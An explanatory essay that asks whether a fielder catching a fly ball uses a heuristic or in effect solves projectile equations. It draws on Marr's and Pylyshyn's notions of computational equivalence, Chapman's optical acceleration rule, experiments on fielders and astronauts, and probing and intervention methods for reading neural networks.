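# Catching a Ball and Solving the Equations: Whether Heuristics and Explicit Calculation Can Be the Same Computation, and What That Means for Reading Neural Networks

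## The fielder, the physicist and what "same computation" could mean

A baseball fielder has a few seconds to reach the place where a fly ball, one hit high into the air, will come down. A physicist who knows the ball's speed and direction off the bat can calculate that place from the equations of motion. Few fielders could do the calculation, and children learn to catch years before they learn any algebra. One account is that the fielder's brain solves the equations without the fielder knowing it. Another is that the brain follows a heuristic, a rule that turns a few observed quantities into an action or answer without working out the full solution. The same question comes up for artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples, because a network trained on physics or arithmetic can reach correct answers by a method nobody designed.

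The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave a well-known version of the first account in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A man who throws a ball high in the air and catches it, Dawkins wrote, "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations" (equations that relate a quantity to its own rate of change). The words "as if" imply only that the catch turns out as it would have if the man had done the calculation. But in the same passage Dawkins supposes that something functionally equivalent to the mathematics happens unconsciously. That is a claim about the brain, and its strength depends on what "functionally equivalent" means.

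### An exchange on Hacker News

In an April 2024 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a former roboticist with the username lisper remarked that professional ball players are extremely good at solving kinematic equations, which describe motion in terms of position, speed and acceleration, at the level of their neurons, though they might well fail a physics test. YeGoblynQueenne, who works on machine learning for mobile robots, objected that players don't solve the equations but use simple heuristics that exploit the senses and the build of the body, such as holding their hands in front of their eyes so that the hands line up with the ball.

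lisper then broke the argument into steps. People can catch without knowing any mathematics. The movements that their muscles make are solutions to kinematic equations, so something in the brain must be doing something that maps onto solving those equations. Neurons, meanwhile, work by electrical and chemical laws that have nothing to do with kinematics, and people who can catch have little insight into how they do it. YeGoblynQueenne disagreed with the step about the mapping, on the ground that two distinct processes can give almost identical results.

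Two of YeGoblynQueenne's other arguments are weaker. The first is that a spider that hunts other spiders plans detours with a few tens of thousands of neurons and has no time to solve equations. But that depends on the equations, and the simplest ones for a thrown ball take only a handful of multiplications. The second is that people would not differ so widely in skill if they all solved the same equations. But differences in eyesight or muscle control could produce that variety even if every brain ran an identical calculation. YeGoblynQueenne's better point applies to models in general. A standard route-finding algorithm may describe how an animal gets around, YeGoblynQueenne argued, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that the animal's brain runs the algorithm.

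lisper conceded more of this than one might expect. The brain's process need not resemble doing mathematics at all. Physicists can work out a particle's path by integrating a quantity, the Lagrangian, along it, and nothing in the particle does any integrating. Whether planets "solve" Newton's equations by moving struck lisper as a deep philosophical question. What lisper would not give up was that some mapping has to exist, since otherwise the right movements would come out by sheer coincidence. Neither of them spelled out what the mapping would have to preserve.

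The third participant, avmich, asked whether the two sides were describing the same thing, since the mapped equation-solving could simply be the heuristic, realised in a trained combination of neural activity. Later, avmich suggested that the heuristic might be a low-degree polynomial that approximates a good solution to the equations. This is a different proposal, because an approximation gives nearly the right answers but may have nothing else in common with the procedure that gives the exact ones.

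Some of the disagreement came from confusion about which motion was being discussed. YeGoblynQueenne had been thinking of the ball's flight, while lisper was also thinking of the fielder's limbs, with seven degrees of freedom in an arm and twenty or thirty in a running catch. Controlling the limbs is hard, but fielders have to do it whether they calculate the landing point or follow a heuristic. We therefore can't use limb control to tell which method they are using, so the discussion from here on is about the ball.

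### Three senses of "the same"

Two systems can match in the output they give for each input, in the steps they take to produce it, or in the physical mechanism that carries out those steps. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) built an influential scheme on this distinction and explained it with a supermarket cash register. At the top level, which Marr called computational theory, the register does addition because the rules people expect a bill to follow (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define that operation and no other. The next level consists of a representation, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. Different hardware can run the same algorithm. A child who adds from right to left may use the same one as the register's wires and transistors, and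 two engineers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

The phrase "same computation" can mislead, because in Marr's sense two devices share a computation if they do the same job for the same reason, however differently they do it. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's top level covers both which function a system computes and why it needs to compute it, and that explaining why requires looking at the system's environment. The physicist's job is to name the ball's landing point, while the fielder's is to get a glove to the ball, and it is an open question whether the fielder needs a landing point to do that.

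Cognitive scientists have a sharper definition of sameness of steps. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, called two systems weakly equivalent if they show the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it by the same algorithm and data structure, which requires the same set of basic operations. Planets fail the stronger standard because, although rules describe their motion, they do not use a representation of those rules to move. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence in terms of states. Each state between input and output under one procedure must correspond to exactly one state under the other, and each transition between states must also have a counterpart. Buller also points out that writers use "functionally equivalent" for both the weak relation and the strong one, and Dawkins's claim about the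 catcher has the same ambiguity.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 illustrates the difference. One procedure adds the numbers in turn, which takes 99 additions and produces the running totals 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on up to 5,050. Another uses the formula n(n+1)/2, adding 1 to 100, multiplying 101 by 100 to get 10,100, and halving the result. The procedures give the same answer for every n, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because nothing in the formula corresponds to the running totals. The running totals and the 10,100 are intermediate variables, which are quantities that a procedure computes on the way from input to output.

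The two procedures also take different amounts of work as the problem grows. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in turn takes 999 additions, while the formula still takes three operations. In his 1984 chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn made this a criterion for whether two systems run the same algorithm. The total number of steps means little, since it depends on the machine, but the number must vary with the input in the same way. He considered such a match necessary for strong equivalence, but not sufficient. Whether two systems match also depends on what counts as one step. For someone who multiplies with pencil and paper, even the formula takes longer as the numbers gain digits.

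The remaining sense of "same computation" is having the same physical mechanism, and it helps least with the fielder's case. The fielder and the physicist both have brains, and lisper's own view was that one brain can deal with a moving ball in two quite different ways, by instinct or by working with symbols.

### The equations of the ball

Suppose that a ball leaves the bat at speed v and at an angle θ above the ground, and that air resistance is negligible. Its speed then splits into a horizontal part, v cos θ, and a vertical part, v sin θ. Gravity, written g and equal to about 9.8 metres per second per second, changes only the vertical part. After t seconds the horizontal distance x and the height y are:

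x = (v cos θ) t

y = (v sin θ) t − ½ g t²

The ball is back at its starting height when y = 0, and solving for t gives the flight time T = 2v sin θ / g. Multiplying T by the horizontal speed gives the landing distance R = v² sin 2θ / g. A ball hit at 30 metres per second and 45 degrees has a horizontal speed of about 21.2 metres per second, stays up for about 4.3 seconds and lands about 92 metres away. A real ball falls short of that because of air drag, and when the equations include drag, physicists usually have to calculate the flight in small time steps.

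Explicit equation-solving means a procedure that represents the quantities in an equation, such as speed, gravity and landing point, and computes the answer from them in steps. Several procedures fit this description, even for this simple ball. A physicist can work out the flight time and multiply it by the horizontal speed. Another can put v and θ straight into the formula for R and never compute a flight time. A computer can simulate the flight a hundredth of a second at a time until the ball reaches the ground, which takes more than four hundred steps for the ball above. All three arrive at the same landing point (the computer with a small rounding error), but no two of them are strongly equivalent. So "the brain solves the projectile equations" does not yet specify an algorithm, and anyone who claims it must also say which intermediate variables the brain computes.

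The fielder also starts from different information, a changing view of a distant ball instead of values for v and θ. To solve the equations explicitly, the fielder's brain would first have to estimate speed and angle from that view. A fielder using a heuristic can skip the estimate, for instance by running so that some feature of the view stays steady.

### What there is to read in a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed simple function to the sum and passes on the output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the units' outputs, called activations, vary with the network's input.

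*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program, which a person can hardly read, and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. Someone reverse engineering such a program has to work out which parts of memory make up one variable, and then what the variable represents. This is harder in one respect for a neural network, because many units respond to several unrelated things. A meaningful quantity may therefore lie in a pattern across many units rather than in any single one.

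A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. Suppose a network has learned to predict the landing distance from v and θ, and a researcher wants to know whether it also represents the flight time, T. The researcher runs the network on thousands of throws, records the activations in one layer, fits a simple formula (often a weighted sum) that predicts T from them, and tests the formula on new throws. If the formula predicts well, the layer contains information about T, but the network may not use that information. The network may not have computed T at all, because v and θ determine T, and a powerful enough probe could calculate it from whatever information about them the layer carries.

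Researchers can go further by intervening, which means changing an internal value while the network runs and checking how this affects the output. For the ball above, one could shift the activations so that the flight time they encode rises from 4.3 seconds to 5, leaving everything else alone. A network that multiplies flight time by horizontal speed should then output about 106 metres, while one that computes the distance directly from v and θ should still output 92, even if a probe can read a flight time in its activations.

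### Telling procedures apart

Behaviour alone can distinguish two procedures if the conditions vary enough. Buller discusses a computer whose outputs fit the formula (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. The product is zero for inputs 1 to 5, so over that range the computer appears simply to repeat its input, but for the input 6 it returns 126. Marr pointed out that different algorithms for perception tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their own first algorithm for depth vision as an account of the brain mainly because of how people performed in such experiments. Researchers can study a fielder or a network in the same way, by finding conditions in which equation-solving and the heuristic predict different behaviour and testing which prediction holds.

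Timing counts as behaviour too. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, which suggests that they went through the digits in memory one at a time. But the digit's position on the list made no difference, so they apparently kept going to the end even after finding it. Few programmers would write the search that way, which is a reason not to assume that a brain uses whichever procedure looks most elegant.

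Answers alone cannot distinguish procedures that agree on every input. Timing can distinguish the two ways of summing, because adding the numbers one by one takes longer as n grows, while the formula hardly slows down. Timing helps little when both procedures need only a few operations for any input, as when one solver calculates a ball's flight time first and another calculates the landing distance directly. Distinguishing those solvers requires evidence about intermediate variables, in this case whether the system computes a flight time. In people, this evidence is mostly indirect. Buller argues that even reaction times cannot decide between rival algorithms unless each type of state in the algorithm corresponds to a regular type of state in the brain. In a network, researchers can record every activation and use a probe to look for the variable.

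The remaining step is to change the variable and check whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm, by the right amount and for many different inputs. This test gives stronger evidence than a successful probe, but it can still mislead because the altered activations may form a combination that never arises when the network runs normally. An odd output may then reflect the alteration more than the algorithm.

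## Running to a fly ball: the rule that follows from the equations

In a short 1968 paper called *Catching a baseball*, the physicist Seville Chapman used the equations of flight to work out how the ball appears to move to a fielder who is already standing in the right place. The pattern is simple enough that a fielder could use it to get there.

### Chapman's result

Take a ball hit straight towards the fielder, and ignore air resistance. Let v now be the ball's horizontal speed alone and w its upward speed as it leaves the bat. Measure heights from the fielder's eye level, and suppose that the ball starts at that level too. In these terms the earlier formulas give a horizontal distance of vt, a height of y = wt − ½gt² and a flight time of T = 2w/g. Since w then equals ½gT, the height becomes:

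y = ½gt(T − t)

A fielder at the landing point stands a distance vT from the bat, so the horizontal distance from fielder to ball is vT − vt, or v(T − t). Call the angle between the fielder's line of sight and the horizontal α. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance:

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

The factor T − t cancels because height and distance both reach zero at time T. The tangent is therefore proportional to t and rises at the constant rate g/(2v) until the catch, even after the ball starts to fall.

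The same thing happens for a fielder who is on the way to the right place. Suppose the fielder starts a distance D behind the landing point and runs in at the constant speed s = D/T, which gets them there exactly on time. At time t the fielder still has s(T − t) to run, and the ball has v(T − t) to go from the other side. The distance between them is (v + s)(T − t), so T − t cancels again:

tan α = gt/(2(v + s))

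This climb is also steady, but slower. If the fielder starts too close to the bat and runs backwards, s is negative and the climb is faster.

*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* explains that the tangent's rate of change corresponds to the speed of the ball's image on a flat plane in front of the eye. On a vertical pane of glass one metre from the eye, the image would be tan α metres above eye level, and for a fielder in the right place it would rise at a constant speed. Researchers call any speeding up or slowing down of the image "optical acceleration", and they call the strategy of running to keep this acceleration at zero "optical acceleration cancellation".

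### Which way to run

Suppose the ball has a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and an upward speed of 20. With g at 9.8, it stays up for 4.08 seconds and lands 61.2 metres away. For a fielder waiting there, the tangent rises by 9.8/30, or 0.327, every second. The angle itself rises by less each second, reaching 18 degrees after one second, 33 after two, 44 after three and 53 at the catch.

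Now put one fielder 5 metres too deep, meaning too far from the bat, and another 5 metres too close. If all three stand still, they see these values of tan α:

| Time after the hit | At the landing point | 5 m too deep | 5 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.327 | 0.295 | 0.366 |
| 2 s | 0.653 | 0.563 | 0.778 |
| 3 s | 0.980 | 0.749 | 1.417 |

If the fielder is too deep, the tangent gains 0.295 in the first second, 0.268 in the second and 0.186 in the third. The image is slowing down, so the fielder should run forward. If the fielder is too close, the gains are 0.366, 0.412 and 0.639, which means the image is speeding up and the fielder should run back.

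This pattern holds in general. For a fielder standing a distance D behind the landing point and L from the bat, differentiating the tangent twice gives an optical acceleration of −gDL/(L − vt)³. As long as the ball is still in front of the fielder, the sign depends only on D, so the image gives the right direction to run from the first instant. The signal gets stronger as the ball travels. For the fielder who is 5 metres too deep, the optical acceleration is about fourteen times larger at three seconds than at one.

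Chapman's rule follows from the projectile equations, but a fielder can use it without solving them. The rate g/(2v) depends on gravity and the ball's horizontal speed, but the fielder doesn't have to separate the two or know what the rate should be, only notice whether it changes. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of Earth's, the image of a ball with the same horizontal speed would climb a sixth as fast, and the rule would work without adjustment. The fielder also never computes the landing point, even as an intermediate step. In Marr's scheme, the equations would belong to the top level, where they explain why the rule suits the task. The algorithm, whose steps are quite different from those of a physicist's calculation, consists of comparing the image's speed with what it was a moment ago and changing pace in response.

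### What air resistance does

The derivation fails with air resistance. The ball loses horizontal speed throughout its flight, so its distance is no longer vt, and its height no longer follows ½gt(T − t). The terms no longer cancel neatly, so a fielder standing at the landing point doesn't see a perfectly steady climb. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) cites an estimate that drag can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. One ball in the paper's experiment travelled 36 metres when it would have gone about 46 in a vacuum.

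They also show why the rule still holds. Suppose a fielder runs so that tan α keeps rising at a steady rate. When the ball comes down to eye level, tan α has a positive, finite value. But tan α is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder, and the height is now zero. The distance must therefore be zero too, so the ball has reached the fielder's eyes. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the flight.

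It also removes a difficulty in Chapman's version. Chapman's fielder runs at one constant speed, and McLeod and Dienes point out that nobody can choose that speed without already knowing where and when the ball will land. In their version, the tangent can climb at any steady rate, and the running speed can vary. Suppose the fielder who was 5 metres too deep watches for one second and then runs so as to keep the tangent climbing at its current rate, 0.285 per second. The fielder moves forward 1.1 metres in the next second, 1.8 in the one after and 2.1 in the time that remains, arriving at the same time as the ball and still running at 2 metres per second.

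*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) proves that a catcher who can keep up with the path prescribed by Chapman's rule will intercept the ball even under disturbances that resemble drag. It also shows that the catcher can rely on optical speed instead of optical acceleration, which human vision detects rather poorly. In simulations with drag, catchers using the rule did better than catchers that predicted the ball's flight without accounting for drag. The predictive catchers did better when the ball's motion included rapid random noise.

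### The gaze heuristic

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation because they leave information out. One of his leading examples is the fielder's rule, which he calls the gaze heuristic. As Höfer and colleagues summarise the claim, the fielder ignores every causal variable needed to compute the trajectory, including the ball's position and velocity.

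This is right about what the fielder has to work out. The causal variables still affect how the fielder runs, because they determine how the image moves. The fielder responds to their combined effect without separating them.

A more practical problem is that the best-known wording of the heuristic can send the fielder the wrong way. It tells the fielder to look at the ball, start running, and adjust speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Suppose the fielder starts at the landing point of the ball above. After one second the tangent of the angle is 0.327. To keep it there until the two-second mark, the fielder would have to be 62 metres from the ball, which means running 31 metres backwards in one second, away from the landing point. McLeod and Dienes reject a constant angle for this reason. A fielder who tried it would set off the wrong way for balls that drop short and overshoot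 on balls that carry deep. The wording makes sense for a ball that is already high and falling in front of the fielder. Gigerenzer has also given a fuller version that matches Chapman's rule, in which the fielder runs back if the ball's rise speeds up and forward if it slows.

### Balls to the side

Chapman's derivation covers only balls that come straight at the fielder. For the sideways part of the run, *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* lists several candidate strategies. One is to keep the bearing angle, the horizontal direction from fielder to ball, constant. This puts the fielder on a collision course with the ball. Sailors use the same principle as a warning, because a ship that stays in the same compass direction while it gets closer is going to collide with theirs.

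McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different rule in 1995, the linear optical trajectory. From the fielder's view, the ball rises above its starting point and drifts to one side. The researchers argued that the fielder runs so that these vertical and horizontal angles grow in a fixed proportion, which makes the ball's image trace a straight line.

McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006), in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, objected that the two angles often don't grow in proportion, and that the straight-line rule doesn't help when the ball comes directly at the fielder, since the horizontal angle then stays at zero. In their own theory, the fielder controls the angles separately, letting the gaze rise at a decreasing rate and turning the head and eyes sideways at a constant rate, which may be zero. At each moment, the vertical condition puts the fielder on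 a circle around the spot beneath the ball, and the horizontal condition puts the fielder on a particular line. The fielder moves to where the circle and line cross, which determines both speed and direction without the fielder choosing either.

To compare the theories, McLeod and colleagues took 165 catches by six amateur players and simulated a fielder following each rule on the same flights. The average gap between simulated and real paths was 19.0 centimetres for their theory and 22.4 for the straight-line rule. When the real fielder reached for the ball, the gaps were 24.4 and 34.3 centimetres. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and the simulations relied heavily on the real catches, since each simulated fielder copied the real one for the first 0.6 seconds and took its target rates from what that fielder had seen. The test also compares one optical rule with another,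 so it provides little evidence about whether fielders predict where the ball will land.

The two camps nearly agree about the forward-and-back part of the run. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), one of whom devised the straight-line rule, accept that fielders cancel optical acceleration even for the strangest flights. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes some of these, towering pop-ups whose paths make loops and cusps near the top. Even professionals sometimes approach them awkwardly. A rule that responds to the ball's present motion would make a fielder wander on such a flight, but a fielder who could calculate the whole path in advance would have no reason to.

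Having several rules also leaves open how a fielder switches between them. *Computational elements of natural vision* raises this question and points to an alternative account that treats catching as an optimal control problem.

### Filming fielders

McLeod and Dienes ran the experiment that did most to establish Chapman's rule. Their six fielders were a professional soccer player, a man who had played professional cricket and four keen amateur cricketers. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each of them, at an angle of 45 degrees and at speeds between 20 and 25 metres per second. The balls came down up to 10 metres in front of or behind the fielder. A video camera recorded each run. McLeod and Dienes calculated the ball's path, including drag, and used the positions of the ball and the fielder to work out what the fielder had seen.

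On long runs the fielders accelerated all the way, on medium runs they reached a speed and held it, and on short runs they sped up and then slowed down. None of these patterns matched Chapman's constant speed. But throughout the runs the optical acceleration stayed close enough to zero to bring the fielder within 2 metres of the ball, roughly the limit of a lunging catch. In a random sample of 42 successful catches, only three showed a statistically reliable departure from zero.

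In one informative miss, a fielder set off backwards too slowly for a ball that was going over his head. The optical acceleration stayed positive, and he kept accelerating until the ball passed just beyond his outstretched hand. On a similar ball that he caught, he stopped accelerating once the optical acceleration reached zero.

The fielders were also still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to go. Someone who knew where the ball would land could run there and wait. McLeod and Dienes tested whether fielders do this by raising the launch angle to 64 degrees, which kept the ball in the air for about four seconds instead of three but landed it at a similar distance. As Chapman's rule predicts, the fielder whose runs they report ran more slowly and again arrived with the ball, rather than using the extra second to get there early.

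Fielders may still know where the ball will land. McLeod and Dienes say that they never tested this directly, and that fielders might know the place without using the knowledge. Others have argued that real outfielders predict the spot, sprint there and wait. McLeod and colleagues reply that the sideways part of their rule allows a fielder to get into line with the ball early. A fielder who is already at the right depth can then stand and wait.

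Chapman's rule also leaves out whether a fielder can reach the ball at all. A fielder who is going to miss can follow the rule until the ball lands. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, examined whether the rule, combined with a fielder's top speed and acceleration, could also explain how people judge if a ball is catchable. They concluded that people must base these judgements on something else.

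### What catchers believe they do

Good catchers can't describe any of this. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who rated themselves above average at ball games how they knew whether to move forwards or backwards. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student was trying to work out the answer on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the rest credited experience. Others thought that a catcher should stay put if the ball's flight peaks halfway between thrower and catcher, run forward if it peaks nearer the thrower, and run back if it peaks nearer the catcher.

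Fielders can't be using this method, because they start running in the correct direction before the ball reaches its highest point. They also can't see when a ball coming at them reaches that point, because their gaze keeps rising smoothly through it. Even if they could, the halfway rule would give the wrong place, because drag makes the flight lopsided.

In a second experiment, 24 students imagined balls on different paths and described how their gaze would move. Their accuracy was as high as 98 per cent for some paths, but it was 28 per cent for a ball caught in front of the eyes, the case that matters most for catching. Most thought their gaze would go up and then come down, presumably because the ball does. They were as confident about this answer as about the others, and the skilled players were no more accurate than the rest.

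Reed and colleagues then had nine students catch balls while thinking about their gaze and, right after, choose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. The researchers filmed each catch, so they knew how the gaze had actually moved. In the catch each student made closest to eye level, it had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the end.

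A person who ran so as to make that last description true would miss the ball, so the belief can't be what controls the running. Reed and colleagues argue that the rule is stored in the strengths of the brain's connections, in a form that a person can't put into words. They cite an artificial network that McLeod and Maass built in 2003, which took the changing angle of gaze as input and gave forward or backward acceleration as output. McLeod and Maass started with many simple variants, kept those that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the surviving network controlled the running so that the angle of gaze increased at a decreasing rate, as it does when people run to catch a ball. Because the angle was the network's only input, the process could hardly have produced anything but a rule about angles. The experiment shows that a small network can hold such a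 rule in its weights, but it doesn't show that the brain does.

The self-reports rule out the idea that people catch by following their conscious theory. They don't settle whether the brain solves the projectile equations, because someone whose brain solved them would probably be just as unable to describe how.

### Changing the flight in mid-air

On an ordinary flight, prediction and the optical rules lead to much the same run. To tell them apart, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls in a room 40 feet square at Brown University (Brown University, 2010). Some of the balls followed physically impossible paths. The researchers tracked each player's head and glove.

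The players ran forwards or backwards in the way that cancels optical acceleration. This did not fit the straight-line rule or the idea that fielders predict the landing point from a mental model of the ball's flight. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

The experiment is evidence against one kind of prediction, in which the fielder looks at the start of the flight, works out the landing point and runs to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the fielder keeps revising the prediction, since new information about the ball would change that fielder's run too. People who normally use a model of the ball's flight may also stop trusting it when the ball does something impossible.

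### Changing gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, modeled a fielder that revises its predictions as the ball flies, and found a way to distinguish this model from the optical rules. The model calculates the landing point and the time left from what the fielder can see and two remembered constants, the strength of gravity and the real size of the ball.

Unlike Chapman's rule, the timing part solves the equations explicitly, with distance, upward speed and flight time as intermediate variables. A ball of diameter d that looks φ radians wide is at a distance d/φ. Multiplying that distance by the rate at which the angle of gaze starts to climb, in radians per second, gives the ball's upward speed w. The flight time is then 2w/g. A soccer ball 22 centimetres across, seen from 61.2 metres, looks about 0.0036 radians wide. On the flight in the worked example,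 a stationary fielder's gaze begins to climb at 0.327 radians per second, which gives a flight time of 4.08 seconds. The method requires good eyesight, since the ball looks only a fifth of a degree wide. McLeod and Dienes had doubted that fielders could rely on such a small image at distances of more than 50 metres.

Someone who assumes Earth's gravity will get the timing wrong when gravity is different. Chapman's rule contains no assumed value of gravity, so a fielder who follows it responds only to how the ball's image moves. Aguado and López-Moliner had 12 volunteers run after virtual soccer balls launched from 40 metres away, and excluded one volunteer because of poor eye-tracking data. They set both gravity and ball size at normal, 10 per cent above normal or 10 per cent below. Each person attempted 900 catches. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and the volunteers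 headed for where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they judged that it had fallen back to eye height.

When gravity was stronger than normal, people's paths bent more on forward runs and less on backward ones. A simulated fielder using the generalised optical rule also ran curved paths, but gravity affected its forward and backward runs symmetrically, unlike those of the real runners. Giving it extra adjustable settings didn't help. The predictive model matched the runners' pattern and fitted their speeds somewhat better, accounting for about 98 per cent of the variation against 94 to 96 per cent for the optical rule.

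In the model's best fit, Earth's gravity had a weight of only 19 per cent and the simulation's gravity had the other 81 per cent. If the model is right, these runners mostly picked up the new gravity from what they saw. The remembered value of Earth's gravity counted for more in the button presses, which people made after the ball had vanished.

Aguado and López-Moliner say that without a change in gravity the two kinds of fielder are almost impossible to tell apart, and they regard Fink's results as compatible with their model. That considerably weakens the older evidence against prediction. Their own task, however, favoured prediction. People had to judge where the ball would land without seeing the end of its flight, and they got no feedback. The ball always landed 3 metres from where they started, after about three and a half seconds, so they could reach it at a slow walk. McLeod and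 Dienes's fielders had to cover up to 10 metres in about the same time. Someone who may well predict the landing point when there is time to spare may only keep the image moving steadily when running flat out. Still, the 2025 result makes it hard to maintain that catchers never use gravity, and experiments in weightlessness give more direct evidence that the brain stores a value for it.

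## Catching in weightlessness: evidence for a stored model of gravity

In 1998, astronauts on the space shuttle mission Neurolab caught balls that came straight down at their hands. On Earth such a ball speeds up on the way, but in orbit it keeps its starting speed. McIntyre, Zago, Berthoz and Lacquaniti (2001) used the experiment to test whether people time a catch only from what they see or also from a stored expectation about gravity. In *Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?*, Faint (2001) reports that a 400-gram ball left a point 1.6 metres above the outstretched hand at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second, while the researchers recorded the rotation of the forearm and the electrical activity of the biceps. The sample was small because the shuttle carried only seven people.

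### Time to contact with and without gravity

People see speed well and acceleration badly. A catcher who relies on vision alone can divide the ball's distance by its current speed to estimate the time to contact, meaning the time left until the ball arrives. This "first-order" estimate is exact for a ball at constant speed and too long for a falling one. A catcher who also uses gravity can do better. For a ball at height h above the hand, moving down at speed v, Indovina, Maffei and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Visual Gravitational Motion in the Human Vestibular Cortex*, give the formula:

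time to contact = (−v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

For the slowest ball at launch, the first-order estimate is 1.6/0.7, or 2.29 seconds, which is correct in orbit. The formula gives 0.50 seconds, which is correct on Earth.

On Earth the astronauts began to rotate the forearm about 200 milliseconds before contact. If a catcher in orbit used the formula and started to move when it gave 0.2 seconds, a ball drifting down at 0.7 metres per second would still be 34 centimetres away. The ball would take 0.48 seconds to arrive, so the catcher would start 0.28 seconds too early. In general, a catcher who aims to start a time λ before contact starts too early by gλ²/(2v), so the error is larger for slower balls.

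A catcher who ignores gravity would also start early in orbit. The first-order estimate is too long on Earth, so a practised catcher would learn to start when the estimate is about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2. In orbit the estimate becomes exact, and the catcher starts 0.05 seconds early at every speed.

| Ball's starting speed | Fall time on Earth | Travel time in orbit | Start before contact in orbit, using gravity | Start before contact in orbit, ignoring gravity |
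|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.50 s | 2.29 s | 0.48 s | 0.25 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.42 s | 0.94 s | 0.32 s | 0.25 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.59 s | 0.27 s | 0.25 s |

An early start is therefore weak evidence for stored gravity. The effect of the ball's speed is better evidence.

### What the astronauts did

In orbit, the biceps activity peaked earlier relative to contact than on Earth. *Egocentric and allocentric reference frames for catching a falling object* (Le Séac'h, Senot and McIntyre, 2009) reports that the timing also varied with the ball's starting speed, as an assumption of downward acceleration predicts. The astronauts still caught the balls, since the task made that easy. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) reports that the astronauts started to rotate the forearm too soon, reversed the movement, possibly because they could see that the ball was late,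 and then made the catch.

McIntyre and colleagues tested the astronauts on days 3, 9 and 15 of the flight. The premature movement shrank and the action became smoother, but on day 15 it still began too early and didn't look like a catch on Earth. The astronauts had not practised the task between sessions, which may partly explain why the early movement persisted. McIntyre and colleagues suspected that the cabin also contributed, because it had a floor, a ceiling and overhead lights, and people mostly kept themselves upright in it.

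The astronauts knew that they were weightless. In *Mental imagery of object motion in weightlessness* (2021), astronauts threw and caught an imaginary ball, and they could mimic weightless motion when asked to. So the process that times a real catch isn't simply based on what the catcher knows, much as the fielders' beliefs about their gaze didn't control how they ran.

A 2026 study by Opsomer, McIntyre and colleagues found a similar persistence in how astronauts grip objects. People grip an object according to the load they expect when moving it. Nautilus' *The Ghost of Microgravity in Astronauts' Brains* reports that the astronauts moved objects fitted with sensors up and down and back and forth before, during and after their flights, and tended to overcompensate with their grip. Earth's gravity still influenced their predictions after several months, according to Neuroscience News' *Why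 the Brain Can't Forget Earth's Gravity in Space*. This sample was also small, and the task involved predicting force rather than the timing needed to catch a ball.

### Altered gravity on the ground

Zago and colleagues recreated the orbital task in a laboratory. A ball fell behind a screen while a projected ball on the screen showed people where it was, and they punched the real ball as it dropped out. When the projected ball came down at constant speed, they punched too early. They improved within five or six trials, then stopped improving before they reached their usual accuracy.

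Jörges and López-Moliner explain that these people had probably neither changed their stored value of gravity nor learned a second one for weightlessness. The data fit a simpler adjustment, in which they waited until about 123 milliseconds before contact, close to the shortest delay at which people can respond to what they see. In the worked example, waiting that long cuts the error for the slowest ball from 280 milliseconds to about 106. The evidence for this adjustment is mixed. Waiting should also make people late for normally accelerating balls. Le Séac'h and colleagues report such a shift in one of the experiments, but Jörges and López-Moliner report that timing for those balls stayed constant.

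The set-up also has a flaw, which Baurès and colleagues pointed out. The real ball behind the screen fell faster than the projected one, so at the lowest speed people had 24 milliseconds to hit it, rather than the 214 suggested by the projection. Zago and colleagues replied that this mismatch nearly vanished at the highest speed, 4.5 metres per second, and people still punched too early.

Experiments with hidden balls avoid this problem. Bosco and colleagues hid part of a ball's curved path and changed gravity along it. People expected the ball too soon when it was weightless, at the right time under normal gravity, and too late when gravity was doubled. In another experiment, La Scaleia and colleagues found a bias towards Earth's gravity even when people had already seen the ball move under gravity only a fifth as strong.

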